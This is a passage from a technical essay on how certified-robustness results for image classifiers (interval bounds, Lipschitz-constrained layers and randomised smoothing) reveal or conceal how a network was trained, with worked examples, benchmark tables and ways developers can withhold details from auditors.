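The search also narrowed other differences. CROWN-IBP gained nearly 6 points of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 over the best published results. At 8/255, all four methods in the main comparison produced some of the best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. Plain IBP and CROWN-IBP did best when ordinary accuracy mattered more, while SABR and MTL-IBP did best when certified accuracy mattered more. A network's two scores at 8/255 may therefore be better evidence of the developer's priorities than of the training method.

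The same researchers found that tuning on the test images, a common practice in this field, had made published scores too high. When they tuned on separate images, every trade-off curve was worse. A developer that avoids this practice will tend to report lower scores than those published for the same method, so a reader who looks up its scores in a published table may pick the wrong row.

Differences in code can be just as misleading. Most of the *CTBENCH* results are for one architecture, but Mao and colleagues also trained a smaller five-layer network with three of the methods. With their own code, the certified accuracies ranged from 92.49% to 92.88%. With an earlier group's code and settings, plain IBP reached only 81.81%, a far larger difference than the one between methods.

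Published scores are therefore good evidence that a developer used some form of certified training, but much less reliable evidence of which form. Scores better than any in the literature may still disclose something valuable, because competitors then know that an improvement exists and can start looking for it.

### Better verifiers would weaken the inference

A reader can infer certified training from a certificate only as long as verifiers fail on robust networks trained in other ways. In *CTBENCH*, the PGD-trained network at 2/255 withstood strong attacks on 72.41% of images. A sound verifier cannot certify an image on which an attack succeeds, so this network's certified accuracy can be at most 72.41%, which is higher than the certified accuracy of any network in the table. If a future verifier proved most of those images, a certified accuracy of 64% would no longer show that the developer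 had used certified training.

The network trained with plain IBP withstood attacks on 56.10% of images, and the verifier proved it robust on 55.99%, so a better verifier could add at most 0.11 points. For MTL-IBP the gap is about 3 points. Better verifiers would mostly raise the scores of networks that were not trained for verification.

The benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe from the 2026 verification competition include vision transformers and an image classifier with 138 million parameters, compared with over 10 million for the seven-layer network in *CTBENCH*. Verifiers are also becoming easier to build. A two-person team took second place in the competition with a verifier it had created in two months, mostly using an AI coding agent.

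The competition doesn't measure what this inference depends on, though. Whoever proposes a benchmark chooses the networks, the images and the radius, and a tool scores as many points for finding a counterexample as for proving a property. So a tool can do well on a network without proving it robust on many ordinary images. The overview of the benchmarks also lists each network's size, layer types and application but not its training method. A fairer test would run the 2026 tools on ordinary and adversarially trained networks at the radii used in certified training.

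The inference still seems to hold at such radii. Many checks ran out of time even on the competition's networks with certified training, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* notes that difficult properties often still can't be proved with a reasonable amount of computation. The inference has already failed at small radii, since Le and Cao's ordinary networks passed most checks at 0.006. The radius needed for a certificate to indicate special training will probably grow as verifiers improve.

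### Saying less while keeping the proof

The easiest premise to weaken is one that the proof never uses. For example, a developer can delete the sentence "We trained this network with interval bounds at 2/255" from a certificate without affecting the proof. The developer can also delete the tightness, the number of unstable neurons and the bounds on each layer, as long as someone the reader trusts has run the check.

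The remaining premise is a statement such as "For this image, the interval bound on every wrong class's score minus the right one's is below zero." The developer can replace it with "A sound verifier proved this image robust." The second statement follows from the first and still implies that the label cannot change. But readers can no longer repeat the calculation from the published bounds. Without the weights, they have to trust whoever ran the verifier, unless the developer proves the bound computation in zero knowledge.

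A developer that reports proving 54% of images with intervals alone has almost certainly used plain IBP or something very close to it, because in *CTBENCH* the same check proves fewer than 1% for STAPS and MTL-IBP. The result of a complete verifier can reveal much less about training, because all six methods then score between 55.99% and 64.41%. The choice among complete verifiers seems to matter little, since two leading ones disagreed about only 15 of 10,000 images on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

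Mao and colleagues run the interval check first and use slower, general verifiers only on the images that fail it. If the developer publishes one combined list of proved images, the reader can't tell which method proved each one. To keep this hidden, the developer would also have to leave out the running times, because if nearly every image took a fraction of a second, the reader could infer that intervals had been enough.

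The main drawback of a complete verifier is computing time. The IBP-trained network at 2/255 took about 3 hours to train and about 36 to certify, while the MTL-IBP network took 10 and 75 hours. Some of this time may be unnecessary. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* reports that cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 left the best trade-offs unchanged and reduced SABR's total verification time at 2/255 from 1,585 to 227 hours. A complete verifier is also a larger and more complicated program than an interval check, so more could be wrong with it.

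A customer may not need exact scores either. All six certified methods in the table satisfy "at least 67% classified correctly and at least 55% proved robust at 2/255", so a reader can't tell from that statement which one was used. A developer that used MTL-IBP would give up the chance to advertise almost 12 more points of ordinary accuracy and 9 more points of certified accuracy. The clinic can measure the ordinary accuracy, so the vaguer statement hides the training method mainly from people who can't query the model.

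It also makes sense for a developer to state only the radius the customer needs. A network that is robust at 4/255 is also robust at 2/255, so if the customer needs 2/255, the developer can leave out the larger figure. This matters most when the proof uses only intervals. In the toy network, the total at x0 is 1.0 and the threshold is 0.7, which leaves a margin of 0.3. The exact range has radius 2ε, so the label is safe for any ε below 0.15. The interval range has radius 4ε, so IBP can prove this only for ε below 0.075.

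Suppose the developer publishes 0.075 as the largest radius it could prove. A clinic that can query the model searches for the smallest change that alters the answer and finds one at about 0.15. Dividing 0.075 by 0.15 gives 0.5, an estimate of the network's tightness that doesn't require access to the weights. For a real network the estimate is only approximate, because an attack may miss the smallest change and larger changes switch neurons on and off. If the developer instead publishes the required radius, the clinic can calculate only a lower limit on the ratio.

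Stating a smaller radius is also the only change here that can hide the use of certified training, because ordinary networks also pass at a small enough radius. It works only if the customer can accept such a small radius and the developer doesn't answer a series of requests at 1/255, 2/255, 3/255 and so on, since the answers would reveal the largest radius at which the network passes.

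## Networks built from Lipschitz-constrained layers

The Lipschitz constant L of a network is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. Anyone who knows an upper bound on L can use a single division to certify that sufficiently small changes to an input won't change the network's answer. The bounds for ordinary networks are far too large for this to be useful, so developers build or train networks to keep L small. They usually name the type of layer they used to do this, although the proof requires only the bound.

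### From a bound on L to a radius

Most Lipschitz certificates measure the Euclidean length of a change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input value. The interval certificates for CIFAR-10 limit the change to each value separately, so the two kinds of radii aren't comparable. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 2/255 is a Euclidean change of 0.43. The most common Euclidean radius for these photographs is 36/255, or 0.14.

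Suppose the winning class leads every other class by at least m. If the input changes by a distance d, the list of scores changes by a length of at most L·d. The lead over a rival shrinks fastest when the winner's score falls and the rival's rises by the same amount c. That change has length √(c² + c²) = √2·c, so c is at most L·d/√2, and the lead shrinks by 2c, which is at most √2·L·d. The label therefore cannot change as long as

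d < m/(√2·L)

With m = 0.5 and L = 1, the radius is 0.5/1.414 = 0.354. If the developer prefers to be vague and states only that L is at most 10, the premise is still true, but the radius falls to 0.035 because it is inversely proportional to the bound on L.

A large lead doesn't show that a network is robust unless L is also bounded. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on the same photograph. An ordinary network's lead of 10.2 disappears within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24. Any valid bound on L for the ordinary network must therefore be at least 10.2/(√2 × 0.07), or about 100.

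The value of L also means little without the lead. Dividing the weights and biases of a network's last layer by 100 makes L and every lead 100 times smaller but leaves all the labels and radii unchanged. Any developer with a finite bound can divide by a large enough number and truthfully claim L ≤ 1, so the claim by itself reveals nothing about training. A reader learns something about training only when the certified radii are larger than an ordinary network could achieve.

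### Why ordinary training makes the bound useless

Computing L exactly is NP-hard for general networks, so the usual method is to bound each layer's Lipschitz constant and multiply the bounds. A matrix stretches inputs by different factors in different directions, and its singular values are the factors along a particular set of perpendicular directions. The largest singular value, called the spectral norm, is the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer. ReLU never magnifies a change in its input, so it contributes a factor of 1 to the product.

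The product of the layers' stretch factors is sometimes exact. In the toy network for interval bounds, the hidden weights [1, 1] and [1, −1] stretch every direction by √2, and the output weights [1, 1] stretch by at most √2, so the product is 2. The network's output was 0.3 above its threshold. With only one score, the certificate's factor of √2 does not apply, and the radius is 0.3/2 = 0.15. This equals the true distance to the threshold and is twice the largest radius that could be proved with interval bounds.

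After ordinary training, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually far higher than the network's true constant, because the product is accurate only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles x1 and halves x2, and the next halves x1 and doubles x2. Together they change nothing, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4. Ten such pairs still change nothing, but their product is 4^10, or about a million.

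The problem is much worse for language models. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) describes a 145-million-parameter transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 10 that reached 21% accuracy on internet text. Matching the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary baseline raised the bound to 10^264. Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

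*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced LipSDP, which calculates a tighter bound from the finished weights by semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation over matrices. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), LipSDP scales very poorly to the deep, wide networks used in practice. Even an exact L wouldn't help much if training had left the decision boundary close to the data.

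### Building the bound into the layers

Mismatched directions don't loosen the bound given by a product of norms if each layer stretches every direction equally. Orthogonal matrices do this because all their singular values are 1, so they preserve every length. Ordinary gradient descent would soon make a matrix non-orthogonal, so developers train an unrestricted matrix θ and have the layer use an orthogonal matrix computed from it.

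*Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (2021) uses the conversion

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, where A = θ − θᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix and θᵀ is θ with its rows and columns swapped. If A has rows [0, 0.5] and [−0.5, 0], then W has rows [0.6, −0.8] and [0.8, 0.6]. Each row has length √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1 and the rows are perpendicular, so W is orthogonal. Every θ gives an orthogonal W, so training can't violate the constraint.

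SOC instead uses the matrix exponential of A, I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, which is also always orthogonal if one sums the whole series. The BRO layer in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses reflections of the form W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) drops the conversion and moves W itself in small steps along the set of orthogonal matrices. Small errors build up, so it resets W to the nearest orthogonal matrix after each pass through the data.

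Some layers guarantee only that they stretch no direction by a factor of more than 1. The almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) divides each column of θ by the square root of a number calculated from θᵀθ. If θ has rows [1, 1] and [0, 1], the result has singular values 1 and 0.41. SLL, a layer based on semidefinite programming, combines the linear part and the activation in one formula that subtracts a correction from the input. CPL is an earlier layer of this type. For a single-number input, its simplest case is x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. This function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but adding separate bounds for its two terms would give 1 + 2 = 3.

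GloRo training, which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, introduced, works with ordinary layers. It adds a "not robust" class to the output. In the form that Brau and colleagues give, the extra class has the score

(runner-up's score) + √2·L·ε

With scores of 1.0 and 0.5, L = 1 and ε = 0.3, the extra class scores 0.924, so the original winner stays ahead and is certified. At ε = 0.4 the extra class scores 1.066 and wins. The extra class is never the correct answer in training, so training can reduce the loss by lowering the product of the layer norms or widening the network's leads. Some later work penalizes the product instead. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) does this for networks that encode data for transmission.

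### What the scores reveal

Hu and colleagues compare methods on CIFAR-10 with extra training images from a generative model. The figures for the older methods come from Lai and colleagues. All figures are percentages of test images.

| Method | Classified correctly | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cayley | 86.7 | 77.7 | 54.3 |
| SOC | 86.6 | 78.2 | 54.1 |
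| SLL | 85.6 | 76.8 | 53.3 |
| Penalty on layer norms | 86.7 | 78.1 | 54.2 |
| BRO | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 |

The first five methods differ by at most 1.5 points at 36/255, so a certified accuracy near 78% gives little basis for guessing the layer type. LipNeXt stands out, but its network has 512 million parameters, while the others have 68 to 83 million. A LipNeXt network with half as many parameters had a certified accuracy of 79.2% at 36/255.

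The scores may reveal more about the training data. An older Cayley network, trained without generated images, certified 61.4% at 36/255, 16 points less than the newer Cayley network. Better architectures and losses explain part of that gap. But in the comparison, networks trained without generated images reached at most 73.2%, while those trained with them reached at least 76.4%. A developer who reports 77% has therefore probably used extra data or found a new method.

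AOL had the highest certified accuracy without extra data at a radius of 108/255 (49.0%), but classified only 71.6% of images correctly. As with interval training, a network's clean and certified accuracy may reflect the radius the developer cared about more than the method.

On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, Hu and colleagues' two-billion-parameter network classified 57.0% of images correctly and certified 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. A version trained for a radius of 1 certified 22.4% at that radius, compared with the previous best of 14.2% in their comparison.

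### The premise the proof needs

A developer who announces "Every layer uses the Cayley transform" is describing how it trained the network. The transform ensures that no layer has a norm above 1, so the product of the layers' norms is at most 1, and therefore L ≤ 1. The certificate uses only L ≤ 1 and the lead.

Hu and colleagues report a comparison of eight methods. If all eight are equally likely, naming the one used reveals log2(8) = 3 bits. The statement "L ≤ 1" is compatible with all eight, because a developer that used a penalty can divide the network's last layer by the product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds. A reader who already knows that the network belongs to this family therefore learns nothing about the method from the statement.

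The layer type is weaker evidence for the bound than a measurement of the finished weights. SOC has to cut its infinite series short, and Lai and colleagues cite earlier work in which the resulting layers could exceed a norm of 1. They also found that LOT, another orthogonal method, produced a non-orthogonal layer from a common choice of starting weights. So the premise that reveals more about training can also be less reliable. An auditor with the weights can calculate the norms, or the developer can prove the bound cryptographically without revealing the weights.

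Checking a layer like SLL requires knowing how its matrices fit together, because their separate norms aren't enough, as the example with −|x| shows. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) identifies one matrix condition that underlies spectral normalisation (dividing a matrix by its largest singular value), orthogonal layers, AOL and CPL. A developer who must make a claim about each layer can say that it meets this condition without saying which construction it uses.

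### Traces in the weights

An auditor can calculate the singular values of every layer. Ordinary training does nothing to make them all equal, so a network in which they all equal 1 was almost certainly trained with an orthogonality constraint or a strong penalty. Hu and colleagues write that AOL, CPL and SLL layers, which aren't strictly orthogonal, also become nearly orthogonal by the end of Lipschitz-based training. GloRo training doesn't require equal singular values, but the product of the layers' norms will still be unusually small.

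The singular values don't show which conversion produced the matrix. The Cayley example gave a matrix with rows [0.6, −0.8] and [0.8, 0.6], which rotates its input by about 53 degrees. The matrix exponential can produce the same rotation from a different A. Someone who has only the weights can therefore check the weight-level premise that all singular values are 1, but not the process premise that the Cayley transform was used.

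BRO layers are easier to recognise. With V = (1, 2), the formula gives rows [0.6, −0.8] and [−0.8, −0.6]. The matrix is symmetric, and applying it twice returns the original input. In a larger square layer, the number of eigenvalues equal to −1 is the number of columns in V, a design choice the developer may not have published. For convolutions, the auditor would have to run the same test on the layer's Fourier transform.

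Reordering the neurons can hide this symmetry. Swapping the two rows gives [−0.8, −0.6] and [0.6, −0.8], which is a rotation, and swapping the matching columns in the next layer keeps the network's function the same. The singular values and the certified radius don't change either. But if V has few columns, the original matrix differs little from the identity, so its large diagonal entries may reveal the original order.

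Activation functions can be just as revealing. MaxMin takes neurons in pairs and outputs the larger value followed by the smaller, so (−1, 3) becomes (3, −1). GroupSort sorts larger groups in the same way. Both preserve the length of their input vector, whereas ReLU sets negative values to zero. Preserving length helps a network that cannot magnify differences between inputs keep its scores well apart. MaxMin is standard in Lipschitz networks and rare elsewhere, so a reader can identify the family from an architecture description that includes it, without seeing the weights.

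Hu and colleagues prove that MaxMin is equivalent to a rotation, followed by an absolute value on half of the neurons, and then the reverse rotation. A developer could merge the rotations into the neighbouring weight matrices without changing the matrices' norms. The description would then contain absolute values instead of MaxMin, but absolute values are also unusual activations, and LipNeXt uses them.

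Converting everything to ReLU would look more ordinary, but it makes the bound much looser. The absolute value |z| equals ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). Splitting z into z and −z has norm √2, and so does adding the two results, so the product of the norms is 2, even though the absolute value has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Over eight hidden layers, this simple conversion multiplies the bound by 2^8 = 256.

A developer who wants to avoid the trace can train with ReLU from the start. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, did this on MNIST and reached a certified accuracy of 95.40% at radius 0.3. The best figure they cite, from convolutional networks with MaxMin, is only 0.3 points higher, but MNIST is an easy task and the gap may be larger on harder ones.

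A developer may constrain a network's layers for reasons other than robustness certificates. Brau and colleagues list uses such as image generators, models of audio circuits and differentially private training. Researchers also use orthogonal layers to train very deep networks. An auditor who finds nearly equal singular values can therefore be confident that the layers were constrained, but less sure why.

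### Hiding the traces by rescaling

Multiplying the inputs of ReLU, MaxMin or the absolute value by a positive number multiplies their outputs by the same number. A developer can therefore multiply one layer's weights and biases by 5 and the next layer's weights by 1/5 without changing the network's function. If both layers were orthogonal, their norms become 5 and 1/5. The product is still 1, so the certified radius stays the same. The evidence that the layers were orthogonal also remains, because the singular values are now all 5 in the first layer and all 1/5 in the second. An auditor can recover the original values of 1 by dividing each singular value by the largest in its layer.

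Scaling each neuron by its own factor can make a layer's singular values unequal without changing the network's function. Suppose a network applies the rotation with rows [0.6, −0.8] and [0.8, 0.6], then ReLU, then another orthogonal layer. If the first neuron's incoming weights are multiplied by 5 and its outgoing weights are divided by 5, while the second neuron is unchanged, the singular values become 5 and 1 in the first layer and 1 and 1/5 in the second. The product of norms rises from 1 to 5 × 1 = 5, so a radius of 0.354 falls to 0.071.

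For two square orthogonal layers, the product always rises to the largest scaling factor divided by the smallest. Even mild scaling compounds in a deep network. If the factors range from 0.95 to 1.05 at each of seven hidden layers, the product can reach (1.05/0.95)^7 = 2.0, which would halve every radius. With MaxMin, both neurons in a pair also need the same factor, because otherwise the scaling could change which one is larger.

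This rescaling is also easy to undo. The rows of a square orthogonal matrix have length 1, so the length of each rescaled row is its scaling factor. An auditor who suspects rescaling can divide each row of the first layer by its factor, multiply the matching column of the second layer by the same factor, and continue through the network.

In networks that aren't orthogonal, scaling neurons can tighten the bound instead. In the earlier example, where one layer doubled x1 and the next halved it, multiplying the first neuron by 1/2 and the second by 2 turns both layers into the identity, and the product falls from 4 to 1. So rescaling can improve the bound for a network trained with GloRo, but not for one whose product is already exact.

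If a ReLU network is small enough for LipSDP, the developer can avoid losing radius by using LipSDP's bound, which doesn't depend on the scaling. LipSDP gives every neuron an adjustable multiplier. Dividing each multiplier by the square of the neuron's scaling factor makes the condition for the rescaled network equivalent to the condition for the original, so the best bound is the same for both.

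Another option is to calculate L from the original weights and release only the rescaled ones. The two networks compute the same function, apart from rounding, so the stated L is still correct. But a recipient who multiplies the released norms gets a looser bound and can't confirm the stated one without undoing the rescaling.

Rescaling can also cause a faulty certifier to report false guarantees. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary digit classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last. This left its true Lipschitz constants essentially unchanged, but the GloRo software of Leino and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified test images. To avoid dividing by zero, the software added 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length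 before dividing by it. With very small weights, this made the calculated norms far too low.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about the code written in it. Their certifier has two stages. The first takes the network's weight matrices and calculates, for each pair of classes, a bound on how fast the difference between their scores can change. The second takes the scores for one input, the radius ε and the stored bounds. It certifies the answer if the top class's score exceeds each other class's score by more than ε times the bound for that pair.

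The first stage must not underestimate the norm, because that would make the radius too large. The usual algorithm, the power method, approaches the norm from below. For a matrix that doubles x1 and leaves x2 alone, the true norm is 2, and starting from (1, 1) the method gives 1.58, then 1.96, then 1.997. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above and gives 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001 for the same matrix. Stopping it early makes the radius smaller than it could be but never makes the certificate false.

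The theorem for the second stage covers every network and every input that could have produced the given scores. If the stored bounds are valid for that network, a certified answer cannot change within ε of the input. The theorem has no premise about training, and the second stage doesn't take the weights as input. Training appears only in the experiments, where the researchers used GloRo training to obtain networks with useful bounds and then removed the extra class.

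The proof also takes a few standard facts about matrices as axioms. The certifier computes with exact fractions, but the theorem does not account for rounding in the network. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, so using it reveals that the network has this architecture.

A clinic that receives full scores could run the second stage itself, since this took only about 8 milliseconds per answer in the researchers' tests. It would need the stored bounds and some reason to trust them. With ten classes there are 45 bounds, one for each pair, and they show how much the last layer's weights differ between classes. The developer can publish only the largest bound and use it for every pair. This weaker premise still supports the certificate, but the radius is smaller for some inputs.

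Calculating the bounds took 17 minutes for the digit classifier and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. The CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy at radius 0.141 was 35.95%, compared with the 78.1% that Tobler and colleagues cite for the best networks without a verified certifier. Unverified software certified the same CIFAR-10 network at only 0.22 points higher, so nearly all of that gap comes from the simple type of network the certifier can handle.

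## Randomised smoothing, a guarantee with no premise about training

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a new one with a certified radius around each input, within which the predicted label is guaranteed not to change. The new classifier adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the original classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label. The proof uses only how often each label comes up, so it needs no premise about training. But the radii are large only if the original classifier labels noisy inputs accurately, which at first required training it on inputs with noise of the same strength. A reader can often work out that strength from the published radii, even if the developer never states it.

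### The theorem

The noise is Gaussian. Each input value changes by an independent random amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change whose Euclidean length is below

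radius = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because a normally distributed number has a 90% chance of falling below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. The theorem also holds if a lower bound replaces pA and an upper bound replaces pB. If σ = 0.5, pA is at least 0.9 and pB is at most 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

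To see why, suppose that an attacker moves the image by a distance d. The cloud of noisy copies moves by the same distance, and the winning label loses some of its votes. Among base classifiers with the same probabilities, the loss is largest when the boundary is flat and perpendicular to the move. With pA = 0.9, such a boundary lies 1.28σ from the image, so the label keeps its majority until d reaches 1.28σ, which is 0.64. Since the base classifier could have this boundary, nobody can prove a larger radius from the probabilities alone.

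Cohen and colleagues note that the theorem "assumes nothing about f", the base classifier. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) formally expresses the smoothing certificate as a function of the class probabilities alone, whereas interval and Lipschitz certificates depend on bounds calculated from the weights.

Nobody can calculate those probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most likely label and another 100,000 to count how often the network predicts it. The count gives a lower bound on pA that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. They then use 1 minus this bound as the upper bound on pB, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(lower bound on pA). If the lower bound is one half or less, the procedure gives no certificate. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that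 bounding pB separately can still give one in such cases. For example, with σ = 0.5, pA = 0.45 and pB = 0.2, the full formula gives a radius of 0.18.

### Why developers trained on noise

The theorem also covers ordinary networks, but it usually gives them tiny radii or none. A typical ImageNet input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 0.5 × √150,528 = 194. Ordinary training doesn't include images this noisy. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) applied smoothing to an ordinary ResNet-50 image classifier and could certify only 4% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 and none at radius 1. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed version of an ordinary network classified between 9% and 16% of images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing.

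Cohen and colleagues therefore added noise to the training images. Their results on ImageNet, in percentages of test images, were the best of their time:

| Radius | Best σ | Classified correctly | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67 | 49 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 57 | 37 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 44 | 19 |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 44 | 12 |

They always trained the base classifier with the same σ they used for smoothing. When they fixed the smoothing σ at 0.5 and varied the training noise, every mismatch lowered certified accuracy, and too little noise seemed to do more harm than too much. A reader who knows σ can therefore make a good guess at the noise in the training data, at least for systems of this type.

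### Working out σ from the radii

Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the best lower bound on pA is 0.001^(1/100,000) = 0.99993. Φ⁻¹ of that is 3.81, so no certified radius can exceed 3.81σ. With 10,000 samples, which some researchers use for ImageNet, the limit is 3.20σ.

| σ | Largest radius with 10,000 samples | Largest radius with 100,000 samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
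| 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 3.20 | 3.81 |

Suppose the hospital publishes a radius for every test image, and many images share the largest value, 1.91. The patients' group can conclude that σ was 0.5 and that the hospital used 100,000 samples, because no other entry in the table is close to 1.91. If the group had considered the three noise levels equally likely, it has learned all log2(3) = 1.58 bits of information about σ from the list.

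A much coarser table can be enough to infer σ. The network with σ = 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 29% at radius 1.5 and zero at radius 2. This sudden drop suggests that the limit lies between these radii. With 100,000 samples, that puts σ between 0.39 and 0.52, and 0.5 is the only usual noise level in that range.

The limit also shows that the original paper contains a misprint. Its summary table lists σ = 0.5 as the best choice for radius 2, with a certified accuracy of 19%, but no certified radius can exceed 1.91 when σ = 0.5. The full results in the appendix show that the 19% belongs to σ = 1.

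Choosing an unusual σ, such as 0.37, doesn't necessarily hide it. With 100,000 copies of each image, the radius is 3.81σ if every copy gets the same label and 3.74σ if exactly one gets a different label. These are the two largest possible radii, and their ratio is 1.019. With 10,000 copies, the largest radius is 3.20σ and the ratio is 1.027. A reader who assumes the usual failure probability of 0.1% can use the ratio to identify the number of copies, and then divide the largest radius by 3.81 or 3.20 to get σ. This requires precise radii and a test set that includes both an image whose copies all get the same label and one with a single exception.

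Publishing pA alongside the radius makes σ easy to calculate. A radius of 0.64 with a lower bound of 0.9 on pA gives σ = 0.64/1.28 = 0.5. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) recommends reporting the distribution of pA because a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius. This makes sense for comparing methods, but a developer who does it and also publishes the radii reveals σ.

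As with interval certificates, a developer can prevent most of this by stating only the radius that the customer needs. "Certified at 0.5" is compatible with all three noise levels. Ordinary accuracy still gives a hint about σ, since the accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10 fell from 77% at σ = 0.25 to 47% at σ = 1. But a clinic that measures 77% can't be sure of σ, because a better base classifier could reach the same accuracy with more noise.

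### Putting a denoiser in front

Salman and colleagues found a way to use randomised smoothing without changing the classifier's training. Their method, denoised smoothing, passes each noisy copy through a denoiser, a network that tries to restore the clean image, and then through an ordinary classifier. The denoiser and classifier together count as the theorem's base classifier, so the proof doesn't change. The method also works when the user can't see the classifier's weights, and Salman and colleagues applied it to commercial image services from Azure, Google, AWS and Clarifai.

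The denoiser was trained partly to restore the image and partly to preserve the label that the classifier gives to the clean image. When the classifier's weights were hidden, other classifiers took its place during this training. A separate denoiser was trained for each noise level σ, so a reader who knows σ still learns something about how part of the system was trained.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, removed this link by using a public diffusion model as the denoiser. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise of many different strengths. During training it receives images of the form

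√a × (clean image) + √(1 − a) × noise

for many values of a between 0 and 1. Smoothing instead produces (clean image) + σ × noise. Multiplying this by √a gives the form that the model expects, provided that σ² = (1 − a)/a. For σ = 0.5, measured on the model's own pixel scale, a is 1/1.25 = 0.8. The developer looks up the matching setting, runs one denoising step and passes the result to the classifier. Running the full generation process usually works worse, because the model invents details that weren't in the original image.

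The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent. The first four rows come from Salman and colleagues, whose figures for noise training are slightly higher than the original ones.

| System | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 4 | 0 |
| The same with a trained denoiser, classifier's weights hidden | 31 | 12 |
| The same with a trained denoiser, classifier's weights available | 33 | 14 |
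| ResNet-50 trained on noise | 52 | 39 |
| Public diffusion model and public classifier | 71.1 | 54.3 |

For comparison, the best Lipschitz-constrained network of Hu and colleagues certified 22.4% at radius 1, though its guarantee is deterministic.

The result in the last row depends heavily on a larger classifier with more training data. When Carlini and colleagues used an ordinary classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, it certified 55.7% at radius 0.5, compared with about 58% to 60% for the better noise-training methods without extra data. So a developer with the same data may lose a few percentage points by training the classifier without noise.

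Another of their experiments shows why σ stops being informative about training. They trained several diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise, then measured how often an ordinary classifier classified the denoised images correctly. A model trained only at σ = 0.25 gave 79.0% accuracy at that level, but 16.2% at σ = 0.5. The standard model, trained on the full range, gave 85.5% and 72.3% at the same two levels. At σ = 0.5 it also beat the model trained specifically at that level, which reached 60.1%. A developer who uses a standard diffusion model can therefore choose σ after all training is finished, and a reader who works out σ learns only a setting of the certification procedure.

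But a reader who doesn't know that the developer used a denoiser could wrongly infer that the classifier was trained on noisy images. An auditor with the classifier's weights could check by adding noise to some images and testing whether accuracy drops sharply without the denoiser.

### The newest methods

The best recent results partly restore the link between σ and training. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, observe that the diffusion model misestimates the noise, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. They train the classifier on denoised images, choosing the noise on which it performs worst, and report the highest certified accuracy yet on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The denoiser's setting during this training depends on σ, so σ again provides evidence about how they trained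 the classifier. Carlini and colleagues had already found that simpler fine-tuning on denoised images raised the 55.7% above to 63.8%, which suggests roughly how much accuracy a developer might lose by skipping such training.

Others vary σ from one image to the next, since a larger σ suits larger radii. Doing this carelessly invalidates the certificate. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) constructs a case in which a slightly altered image, still inside the supposedly safe radius, gets a different σ and therefore a different label.

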